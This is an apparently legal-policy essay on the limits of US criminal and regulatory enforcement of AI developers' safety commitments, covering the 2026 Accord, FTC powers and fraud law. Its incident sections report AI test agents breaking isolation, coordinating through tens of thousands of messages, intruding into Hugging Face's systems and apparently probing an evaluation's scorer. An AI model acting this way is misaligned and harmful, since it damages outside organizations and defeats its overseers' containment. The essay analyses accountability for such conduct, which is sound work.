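# Can the US Government Enforce AI Companies' Safety Commitments? Criminal and Regulatory Powers and Their Limits

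## Safety commitments, their enforcers, and what adequate enforcement means

A safety commitment is a developer's promise about how it will test, contain, secure or audit its artificial intelligence (AI) models, or about when it will hold a model back. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made many such commitments since 2023. No federal statute requires an American company to get permission before it trains or releases one of these models, so most of the commitments are voluntary. Whether the US government can enforce them depends largely on consumer protection, securities fraud, computer crime and export control laws, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

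Enforcement became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had broken into other organizations' systems. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement about internal controls and audits. "Super Intelligence" here means ordinary AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the new term, which for now has the same legal meaning as "AI". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, but that does not make it legally binding.

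### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its agents had likely carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them that day. By this account, OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable source a week after the intrusion ended. That delay matters legally because many offenses depend on what people knew and when.

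On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports with more detail. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, put the number of agents at about 1,200 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's interpretation is that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim, if it was an aim at all.

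OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company itself decided to pause and when to resume.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had reported agents hacking into other companies' systems, according to Reuters reporting in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), describes the July intrusion as part of a wave of "autonomous cybersecurity breaches" and links them to growing pressure from some federal agencies.

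### What makes a commitment binding

Two safety commitments can read almost identically on a company's website but have very different legal force, depending on whether the obligation comes from the company's reputation, its internal policy, a contract or a statute.

Public pledges depend on companies' concern for their reputations. In July 2023 the Biden administration brought seven companies to the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and published the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies' promises included testing their systems before release and protecting the files that make up a trained model. More companies joined that September. Four of the original seven signed the Accord three years later. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the 2026 meeting but did not sign,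 and that Amazon's founder did not sign either.

A safety framework sets out in more detail which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger level. But the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February without that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

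One argument for the new condition is that a developer that stops alone loses ground while the technology advances elsewhere, possibly under less careful developers. But the promise now lapses when the race is closest, which is when a pause would set the company back most and when outsiders might most want one.

Nothing public suggests that the rewrite broke any law. Anthropic changed the text openly, and a company that announces a new policy has not misled anyone about the policy it now follows. A regulator would have had something to investigate if Anthropic had ignored the old pledge while still advertising it, but no regulator could have kept that pledge in force.

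A contract lets someone other than the company enforce the company's promise. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) gives a small example: businesses that want to supply AI for America.gov, the federal government's new services portal, must accept a zero-data-retention policy. A supplier that kept the data would be in breach, and the government could end the contract or claim damages. Contracts are limited in reach, however, because an agency that buys a chatbot can set terms for that chatbot but gains no general right to supervise how the supplier trains its next model.

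Some commitments to the government are harder to classify because their text is not public. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before their public release. Three months later the framework behind it was still unpublished. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organizations asked the President to release it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the participating companies owe the government anything a court would enforce.

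Statutory duties are the firmest because they apply whether or not a company would have volunteered. So far they come from the states, several of which now require transparency plans, incident reports or, in Illinois, safety audits. But a statute can require developers to publish a framework and follow it, yet still let them decide how strict it is.

### Reading the Accord closely

The Accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure problems get fixed. AP notes that the companies were already taking or had promised some of these steps.

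Nothing in that list is trivial, but the verbs are the problem, as a former government negotiator argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The author's team worked for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national-security risks and negotiates conditions with the companies. The author writes that government lawyers there would immediately strike out "believe" and "should" and want "will" or "shall" instead, because nobody can show that a sentence with the weaker verbs is false.

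*Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) quotes passages from the accord, and *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes it at greater length, so that test can be applied to the quoted text sentence by sentence.

| Wording in the Accord | Could a signatory break it? |
|---|---|
| "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" | No. It is a statement of opinion. |
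| "we believe each company should implement" the four layers | No. It is an opinion about what companies ought to do. |
| "each of our companies are committed to doing this" | Perhaps. A company that never intended to build the controls would have made a false statement. The sentence has no deadline. |
| The companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" | Yes, if they stopped meeting, though nobody has defined "regularly". |
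| "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" | No. It commits nobody to anything. |

An enforcer would look hardest at the sentence about being "committed". The sentences around it concern companies in general, but this one describes the present position of the six companies themselves, so it could be untrue. Even so, a company could defend itself for a long time by replying that it was still working on the controls, or that the ones it had were "robust".

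The promise to meet is the clearest in the document, but it carries a legal risk for companies that keep it. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among developers to "pace" AI development.

Press reports have sometimes made the Accord sound stricter than it is. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* says it "mandates" the four layers, but that verb is the newspaper's own. The President's signature does not make the Accord binding either. Under ordinary contract law, a promise binds when the other side gives something for it, and the government gave nothing. The signatories also did not provide for enforcement. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that there is no penalty, supervising agency or certification process, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories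 agreed on no common testing method.

The commitments became somewhat more specific on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to the White House, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, all by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date.

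These promises are better. Whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 is a question of fact that an outsider could hope to answer, though the promise about the board committee is worded less firmly. But missing the deadline still has no legal consequence of its own. It would matter legally only if another law applied, for example because the company had told customers or investors that the auditor was in place.

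The Accord could also gain legal weight more slowly. Arnold & Porter observe that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. Courts judging negligence ask what a reasonable company would have done. If the largest developers all agree that a reasonable company hires an outside auditor, a developer without one may have to justify that choice in court after an accident.

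### Who can enforce, and what they must prove

The government has three main ways to act against a company that has broken a legal duty, and they differ in what officials must prove and who decides.

A criminal case is the hardest to win. Prosecutors must prove every element of the offense beyond reasonable doubt, and in a federal trial the jury must be unanimous. Most serious offenses require criminal intent, a state of mind that may be purpose, knowledge, recklessness or, less often, negligence. Individuals can go to prison, and companies can be convicted too. Federal courts hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The July incident is an awkward fit for criminal prosecution, partly because an AI agent is not an employee.

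When the government brings a civil case, it usually has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. It often does not have to prove intent either. Under consumer law, for example, a company can commit deception in good faith if it makes a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably. A court can impose money penalties where a statute provides for them, and it can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop.

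Administrative enforcement begins inside an agency, under powers granted by Congress. The agency may hold a hearing and issue an order, or settle through a consent order, which binds the company to stated duties with penalties for breaking them. Contested facts usually have to meet the same more-likely-than-not standard, which the Supreme Court approved for Securities and Exchange Commission proceedings in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Court narrowed the commission's in-house powers in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), holding that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury trial in court.

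Licensing is the exception to most of this. When an activity is unlawful without a license, the agency that controls the license can refuse it without proving wrongdoing, and the applicant has to show that it should be granted.

| Enforcer | What it can pursue | Route and usual burden |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Federal crimes; civil claims on behalf of the United States | Criminal: beyond reasonable doubt. Civil: more likely than not. |
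| Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Administrative orders and civil suits: more likely than not. It cannot prosecute crimes. |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | False or misleading statements to investors | Civil suits and administrative orders: more likely than not. It refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department. |
| Commerce Department | Exports of controlled chips, software and technology | Licensing: no proof of wrongdoing needed to refuse. Administrative penalties: more likely than not. |
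| State attorneys general | Breaches of state consumer law and state AI safety law | Mostly civil suits: more likely than not. |

No body in the table is responsible for supervising frontier AI as a whole. Each can act against a developer only when the developer's conduct falls within its own jurisdiction. The Federal Trade Commission might investigate a false statement about containment that misled customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission might investigate one that misled investors. If a company did containment badly but made no statement about it, neither agency would have an obvious case of deception.

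### Five questions for judging a power

A power can exist in the statute book and still be useless against a particular broken promise. Five questions help to tell the difference:

1. Is there a binding duty?
2. Can the government see a breach?
3. Can it act before harm?
4. Is the sanction large enough?
5. Will anyone use it?

They overlap with the standard for foreign-investment agreements. By law, the conditions that CFIUS negotiates must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to Homeland Security News Wire. An enforceable condition needs a binding duty and a sanction, while verification and monitoring are ways to detect a breach. "Effective" covers most of the rest, since a condition is not effective if it takes effect only after the damage is done or costs less to break than to keep. CFIUS negotiators also have an advantage that the Accord's drafters lacked.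 The company wants its deal to go through and the President can block it, which lets negotiators get the binding word "shall" into the text.

The Accord compares badly on visibility. The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and no agency supervises compliance, so a damning audit could never leave the company. The July incident instead became public through disclosures by the victim and the developer, and then through reports by outside researchers, none of which came from a government inspector. This process worked tolerably well, but it began with a victim that noticed the intrusion and disclosed it. A containment failure with no outside victim, or with a victim that noticed nothing, might never become public.

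Adequate enforcement must also come in time, which is harder still. The intrusion was over within three days, and OpenAI traced it a week later. A lawsuit filed the next morning would have come too late for Hugging Face. To prevent such an event, officials would need a power they could use earlier, such as a license with conditions on how a company runs dangerous evaluations. Failing that, they would need a stop order, a binding instruction to halt an activity before a court has found any violation. But a stop order depends on good information, and in mid-July OpenAI itself had not yet worked out what its agents had done.

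The former CFIUS negotiator's main complaint is that nothing in the Accord changes the companies' "commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities". A fine changes those incentives if, after being discounted for the chance that the company is never caught, it exceeds what the company expects to gain by continuing. That gain may be very large for a developer in a close race, so an order that delays a model by several months could deter it more than almost any ordinary fine.

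The CFIUS standard has no counterpart to the fifth question because it governs how officials draft an agreement, not whether they are willing to enforce it. The federal government has sent conflicting signals about its willingness to enforce. Trump has praised "tremendous self-policing", yet the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into leading AI companies. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body that Trump announced on 4 October, is considering how existing liability laws might apply to these companies, according to Baker Botts. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027.

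The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases and develop guidance on prosecutions, under a memorandum of 13 October that Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes. If the task force asks, the department's other offices should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. That could produce more consistent cases, but it also gives a few senior appointees an early view of every case they ask about. Under the same memorandum, those appointees are also to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is in a similar position, since he helps to lead a Super Intelligence Force whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in the technology, but state attorneys general do not report to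 any of these officials.

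## Misleading claims and unfair practices: the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the closest thing in US law to a general ban on misleading customers. Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". That wording is not specific to any industry or technology, so the FTC has used it against false advertisements, careless data storage and dishonest apps without needing a new statute for each.

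Breaking a safety commitment does not in itself violate Section 5, so the FTC must show deception or unfairness. Deception concerns what a company led its customers to believe, while unfairness concerns the injury its conduct causes, whatever it said. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the Accord, but this is true only where it can show deception or unfairness.

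### When a broken promise is deception

The FTC's 1983 policy statement defines deception as a company's representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and that is material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that any particular customer believed the claim.

Suppose a developer promises on its website that "we will publish a risk assessment before release", then releases a model without publishing one. The promise is specific enough to check, because the assessment either was or was not online on release day. Good faith does not excuse a misleading claim, so the company would have a weak defense if it answered that it had honestly described a plan that later changed. If the promise was still on the website on release day, the company was by then advertising something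 it knew to be untrue. The FTC has brought many similar privacy cases against companies whose systems did not follow their published policies.

Materiality is harder to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can rebut the presumption, and developers often write safety commitments for governments, researchers and journalists. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework has probably never opened the developer's safety framework. Assessing whether the model could help to make biological weapons protects that customer as a member of the public, but the customer would probably have bought the subscription without the assessment. The FTC does not have to show that a customer relied on the promise, but it does need a plausible account of how the promise could have influenced a purchase.

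It is easier to show that a safety promise affected a purchase when the customer is a business. A bank that wants to run a model inside its own systems has good reason to ask how the developer tested it, and the FTC has long treated businesses as consumers when they are the buyers. If the developer's sales staff sent the bank the safety framework, the framework's promises were part of the sales pitch. A promise that is barely enforceable in a policy document read only by specialists can therefore be enforceable on a sales page.

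The FTC has almost no basis for acting against a company that merely says "We take safety seriously." Lawyers call such vague praise puffery, and the commission generally does not pursue it because ordinary customers discount it. A developer that had dismissed its entire safety staff might be an exception, but even then investigators would look for a more concrete claim and rely on that instead if they found one.

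The Accord's wording is close to "We believe each company should hire an auditor." Under the 1983 statement, an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it, or if reasonable consumers would take it as an implied statement of fact. The FTC could argue that customers will assume a company that says this has an auditor. But the sentence is about what companies ought to do, and a company without an auditor could sincerely believe it. The promises that the White House reported on 3 December would give the FTC a stronger basis for a case. If a signatory told customers in January that it had hired an auditor when it had not, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case.

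A company can also withdraw a promise, but the FTC may object if the company applies the change to something customers provided under the old terms. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had collected customers' personal data under a promise not to share it, then changed its privacy policy and rented out the data it already held. Safety commitments rarely raise this problem, since a developer that drops a promise to pause training does not misuse anything its customers gave it.

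### Unfairness and a failed test

If the developer promised nothing, the FTC would have to rely on its authority over unfair practices. Under the test Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The commission's data-security cases are the best guide to how this might apply to careless testing. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times. According to the FTC, they took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that it was itself a victim and that the FTC had never told hotels what security they needed. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia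 rejected both arguments. The court held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when criminals directly cause it, and that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before the 2026 incidents, proposes using these cases as a template for AI. The FTC could argue that developing models without accepted safety practices is unfair, then negotiate settlements that require those practices and outside audits.

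If a developer's agents broke into another organization's systems during testing, as happened in July, whether the injury was substantial would depend on the facts. Stolen money or sensitive data would probably qualify, as would a small loss to each of many people, but an intrusion that an engineer stops in an afternoon might not. The FTC could easily show that the injury was not reasonably avoidable, because people outside the developer cannot protect themselves from a test they do not know about.

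The argument would probably be about benefits. The developer could say that testing models for hacking skills makes everyone safer. The FTC would answer that it objects only to testing without adequate isolation, and that skimping on isolation mostly just saves the developer time and money. I expect judges would want evidence on what better isolation would have cost and whether the test would still have measured anything useful.

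The case would differ from *Wyndham* in two ways. First, the injured people would not be the developer's customers, but that would not necessarily defeat the FTC's claim. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the appeals court for the western states found an online check service liable for unfairness because fraudsters had used it to draw checks on strangers' bank accounts. Second, the FTC's case would be stronger because a developer that runs its own agents has no independent wrongdoer to blame, whereas Wyndham could blame the criminals who broke in.

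Even if the FTC proved that a practice was unfair, it would still have to write an order specific enough to enforce. At LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, an employee had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the appeals court in Atlanta assumed that the lax security was unfair but threw out the order because it did not require the company to stop any particular act. A judge deciding later whether LabMD had broken the order would have had no clear standard to apply.

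An order to "test models safely" would have the same defect. A better order might require the developer to cut its evaluation machines off from the internet, log every attempted connection and have a named employee approve exceptions. But a list that suits this year's agents may do little to contain next year's, and the FTC would need people who know enough about evaluations to write it. The agency might do best to borrow from the developer's own safety framework, since a company would find it hard to argue that its own precautions are unreasonable.

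Neither *Wyndham* nor *LabMD* binds judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. But the statute lets a company challenge a commission order in any appeals region where it does business. A large AI company has customers in Florida and Georgia, so it could take its challenge to the court that decided *LabMD*.

### From a demand for documents to a fine

FTC cases usually begin with a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers or testimony. The recipient can petition the commission to narrow or cancel it. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

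When the commissioners have reason to believe that a company has broken the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. The case then goes to an administrative judge inside the agency, whose decision the company can appeal to the commissioners and then to a court. The FTC can instead ask a federal court for an injunction.

Many companies settle through a consent order, which often lasts 20 years and usually involves no admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that most of the data-security cases ended this way, with required security practices and outside audits. In several, the company also had to delete models it had developed with illegally collected data. Deletion would be a severe penalty for a frontier developer, but it is not an obvious remedy for a containment failure, because poor isolation during a test does not help produce the model, as the violations in the earlier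 cases did.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) correctly says that the agency's investigations can result in civil penalties, but it doesn't explain when. Penalties are available mainly when a company breaks an existing order or a formal FTC rule. They are also available when a company knows that the commission has already condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. The FTC has no rule on AI containment and has not litigated a case about it. The usual justification for these limits is that "unfair" and "deceptive" are very broad words, so a company should get a specific warning before it has to pay.

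The maximum penalty for a single breach is also modest. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (October 26 – November 6, 2026)* puts it at $53,088 per violation of the FTC's rule against impersonation, and the same ceiling applies to breaches of an order. Each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation, so one breach could reach about $19.4 million over a year.

For decades the FTC partly filled the gap by asking federal courts to make first-time offenders give back what they had earned. It relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which mentions injunctions but not money. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), ruling unanimously that Section 13(b) did not authorize a lower court's order for a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion.

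The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route. It must first win an administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that used a false safety claim to sell subscriptions would therefore have a good chance of keeping the money. Commissioner Mark Meador has argued in testimony for restoring the old power, according to PYMNTS.

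Repeat violations are much more expensive. In 2012 the FTC finalized a consent order with Facebook, without a fine, over allegations that it had misled users about privacy. In 2019 the commission alleged that Facebook had broken the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every quarter. The Accord describes a similar board committee for AI, but Facebook's was compulsory.

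Two of the five commissioners voted against the Facebook settlement because they thought it was too weak. Even so, the settlement shows why a first order can matter. The 2012 order cost Facebook little at the time, but without it the FTC would have had no comparable claim to penalties in 2019.

This sequence is likely to achieve less in AI, for two reasons. Facebook had so many users that the number of possible violations was enormous, whereas a containment failure may amount to a handful of breaches. Seven years is also a long time for a frontier developer, which may release several generations of models before a second case starts.

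### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC launched its investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It became public on 30 September. Ruberry (2026) points out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that this was the day after the Accord was signed.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also includes METR, the nonprofit that examined the July intrusion. Section 5 mostly covers organizations that operate for profit, so METR may be more useful to the FTC as a witness than as a defendant. Its inclusion could still make outside evaluators warier of putting candid findings in writing.

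On 14 October the commission sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, but the account of their contents comes from one unnamed source. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. These materials would suit a deception case, because investigators could compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The incident records might support an unfairness case on their own.

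On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By 4 November, the commission had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

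At a conference in Austin on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that the developers who instruct AI agents should be liable for the harm the agents cause, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He objected to describing agents as if they "break loose" with wills of their own, and said that reviews of audit trails had shown the systems carrying out instructions.

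That last claim is hard to reconcile with METR's account of July, in which agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. The disagreement may not matter much for Section 5, because neither deception nor unfairness requires intent. The FTC would ask what precautions the developer took, whether the agent followed a careless instruction or departed from a careful one.

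Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could apply to AI developers. No general federal law requires companies to tell customers about a breach, and the FTC's own notification rules cover only certain health records and financial businesses. In other cases, the FTC has to argue that failing to disclose a breach was deceptive or unfair. That argument could work against a developer that kept advertising its security after its agents had exposed customers' data, but it would be harder to make if the agents had harmed only people who weren't its customers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to report some incidents, according to Ars Technica reporting that Infobae cites.

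### The Rytr order

In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr through a consent order over its AI writing tool, which could, among other things, produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the FTC should not penalize the developer of a general-purpose tool because other people could misuse it. By the end of 2025 he was chairman and the commission had vacated the order, concluding that the original case did not meet the requirements of Section 5 and had burdened innovation.

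A person can believe that the Rytr order was a mistake and still believe that OpenAI should answer for the July intrusion. Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI ran the agents itself and another organization suffered the intrusion.

The reasoning is a bigger obstacle to FTC action before an accident. The statute covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the FTC can also pursue companies that give others the means to deceive. The commission relied on both ideas in its case against Rytr, then decided the case was inadequate. A developer whose sloppy containment had not yet hurt anyone would cite that decision. A future commission could take a different view but would have to explain why.

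### Does Section 5 pass the five tests?

Section 5 legally bars companies from misleading or unfairly injuring consumers, but it does not directly require a developer to publish an assessment or hire an auditor. This gives developers an incentive to promise less, because a more detailed safety framework contains more claims for the FTC to check. A company that promises nothing is exposed only to an unfairness case, which is usually harder to win.

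The commission has broad powers to gather information. It can demand evidence in an investigation, and Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it study an industry without alleging any wrongdoing. On 28 October it ordered nine companies to explain within 45 days how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to Hunton's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). It could send similar orders to frontier developers about containment.

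The FTC has no inspectors inside AI companies and may learn about an incident only when somebody discloses it. Curi reports that the Super Intelligence Force has announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately. The FTC could punish a company for ignoring that instruction only if failing to report also broke a law the commission enforces.

The power's main weakness is in preventing harm before it occurs. The FTC can ask a judge for a preliminary injunction, its nearest equivalent to a stop order, but Section 13(b) allows this only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the appeals court in Philadelphia would not let the agency use Section 13(b) against conduct that had ended almost five years earlier. A developer that had fixed its test environment could similarly argue that its violation was over, though a recent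 incident would give the FTC a better case for expecting another. In 2025 Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency would wait for problems to occur before it acted on AI (Smalley, *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*).

The sanction for a first violation is probably too small to change a company's behavior. A consent order brings audits and legal costs, and Anthropic warned prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant expense and changes to its models' design, according to Curi. But companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that the threat of a sanction is changing Anthropic's behavior. A second violation could be far more costly, but no public FTC order binds Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither is close to Facebook's position in 2019.

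The current investigation is the best evidence that the FTC will use this power. Yet Ferguson told a Senate committee in April that the FTC should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). The commission is also close to the White House. Trump fired its two Democratic members in 2025, and only two of its five seats are now filled, both by Republicans, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama, *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. In written testimony to the Senate, the FTC (2026) described itself as often "the tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities. A commission this close to the President might drop good cases or pursue weak ones depending on whether he likes the company.

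The commission has also read Section 5 broadly when that suits those priorities. In July it proposed a policy statement on AI developers that alter their models' outputs, including to comply with state law (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). The proposal asserts that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful answers (quoted in Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). Under this theory, a company could deceive consumers by failing to meet that expectation, even if it never promised truthful answers. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the statement exceeds the commission's authority under Section 5 and violates the First Amendment. If the theory survives, a future commission could try to apply it to safety, since customers presumably also expect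 that a developer's agents will not break into other people's computers.

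## Fraud and false statements: when a broken promise is a crime

The FTC can act against a company that misled its customers in good faith, but a prosecutor who charges fraud must prove intent to deceive. A developer that sincerely promised to test its models and later skipped the test broke its promise without lying, and in most circumstances that is not a crime under US law.

### Promises that are false from the start

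The leading case comes from the mortgage crisis. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, had agreed to sell home loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress set up to buy mortgages from lenders. Its contracts promised loans of "investment quality". According to *The Second Circuit Polices the Contract-Tort Boundary* (Klass, 2016), Countrywide deliberately broke that promise by delivering many loans it knew were bad. The government sued under a statute that imposes civil penalties for mail and wire fraud affecting federally insured banks, so it had to prove the elements of a crime, but only to the civil standard. The government won at trial, and the judge ordered Bank of America, which had bought Countrywide, to pay $1.27 billion and a former executive to pay $1 million.

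In May 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed both judgments, as the law firm Dorsey (2016) reported. The court held that when the alleged lie is a promise in a contract, the government "must prove fraudulent intent at the time of contract execution" (quoted in Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit* (2016)). A later breach, even a willful one, does not prove fraud. The government had not shown that Countrywide meant to break the promise when it signed, or that it made any new false statement about the loans afterwards.

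The rule sensibly keeps prosecutors from treating any deliberate breach of contract as a felony. Companies often break contracts when keeping them becomes too expensive, and the usual remedy is damages. But the rule leaves a bigger gap for safety commitments than it did for mortgages, because Fannie Mae had a contract it could sue on, whereas a developer's public pledge is usually not a contract with anyone.

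The Second Circuit's decisions do not bind judges in California, but courts across the country apply the old principle behind them. Suppose a developer promises its business customers in January that it will test its next model for hacking skills before release, then releases the model untested in June. Whether this could be fraud depends on the other evidence.

| What the evidence shows | Could it be fraud? |
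|---|---|
| In January executives planned to run the test. In June they canceled it to beat a competitor. | Probably not. They broke a sincere promise. |
| In January executives had already decided not to run the test. | Yes. The promise was false when they made it. |
| In January executives had no idea whether the company was able to run the test. | Perhaps. Recklessness about the truth can be enough. |
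| In June sales staff who knew about the cancellation told customers that the model had passed. | Yes. This is a new false statement about a past event. |

Prosecutors would find it hard to prove that executives had already decided in January not to run the test. The Second Circuit accepts that fraudulent intent usually has to be inferred from circumstantial evidence, but it refused to infer intent from the breach of a contractual promise alone, in a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi. Investigators would look for a January budget with no money for the test, or a message describing the pledge as marketing.

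The false statement in June is easier to prove. It is also more likely to happen, because customers will ask a company that promised a test how the test went. A company that says nothing is harder to prosecute, because silence is generally not fraud unless the company had a duty to speak or had said something that its silence made misleading. If the January promise was still in the sales materials in June, prosecutors could argue that it misled new customers, but they would have to show that somebody left it there to deceive them.

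Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". That label would not excuse a false statement in the policy. But a developer that openly reserves the right to change its framework is harder to accuse of lying about its plans.

### Who loses money or property?

A lie about safety is wire fraud only if it is part of a scheme to get money or property. Prosecutors must prove that the scheme existed, that it involved a material falsehood, that the defendant intended to defraud, and that someone used interstate electronic communications to carry it out. Almost any email or web page satisfies the last element. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years in prison.

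The Supreme Court has recently clarified the property requirement in two cases. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a contractor helped shape the bidding rules for a $750 million development in Buffalo so that his own company would win. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the nonprofit that awarded the contract of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. The Court unanimously held that such information is not property.

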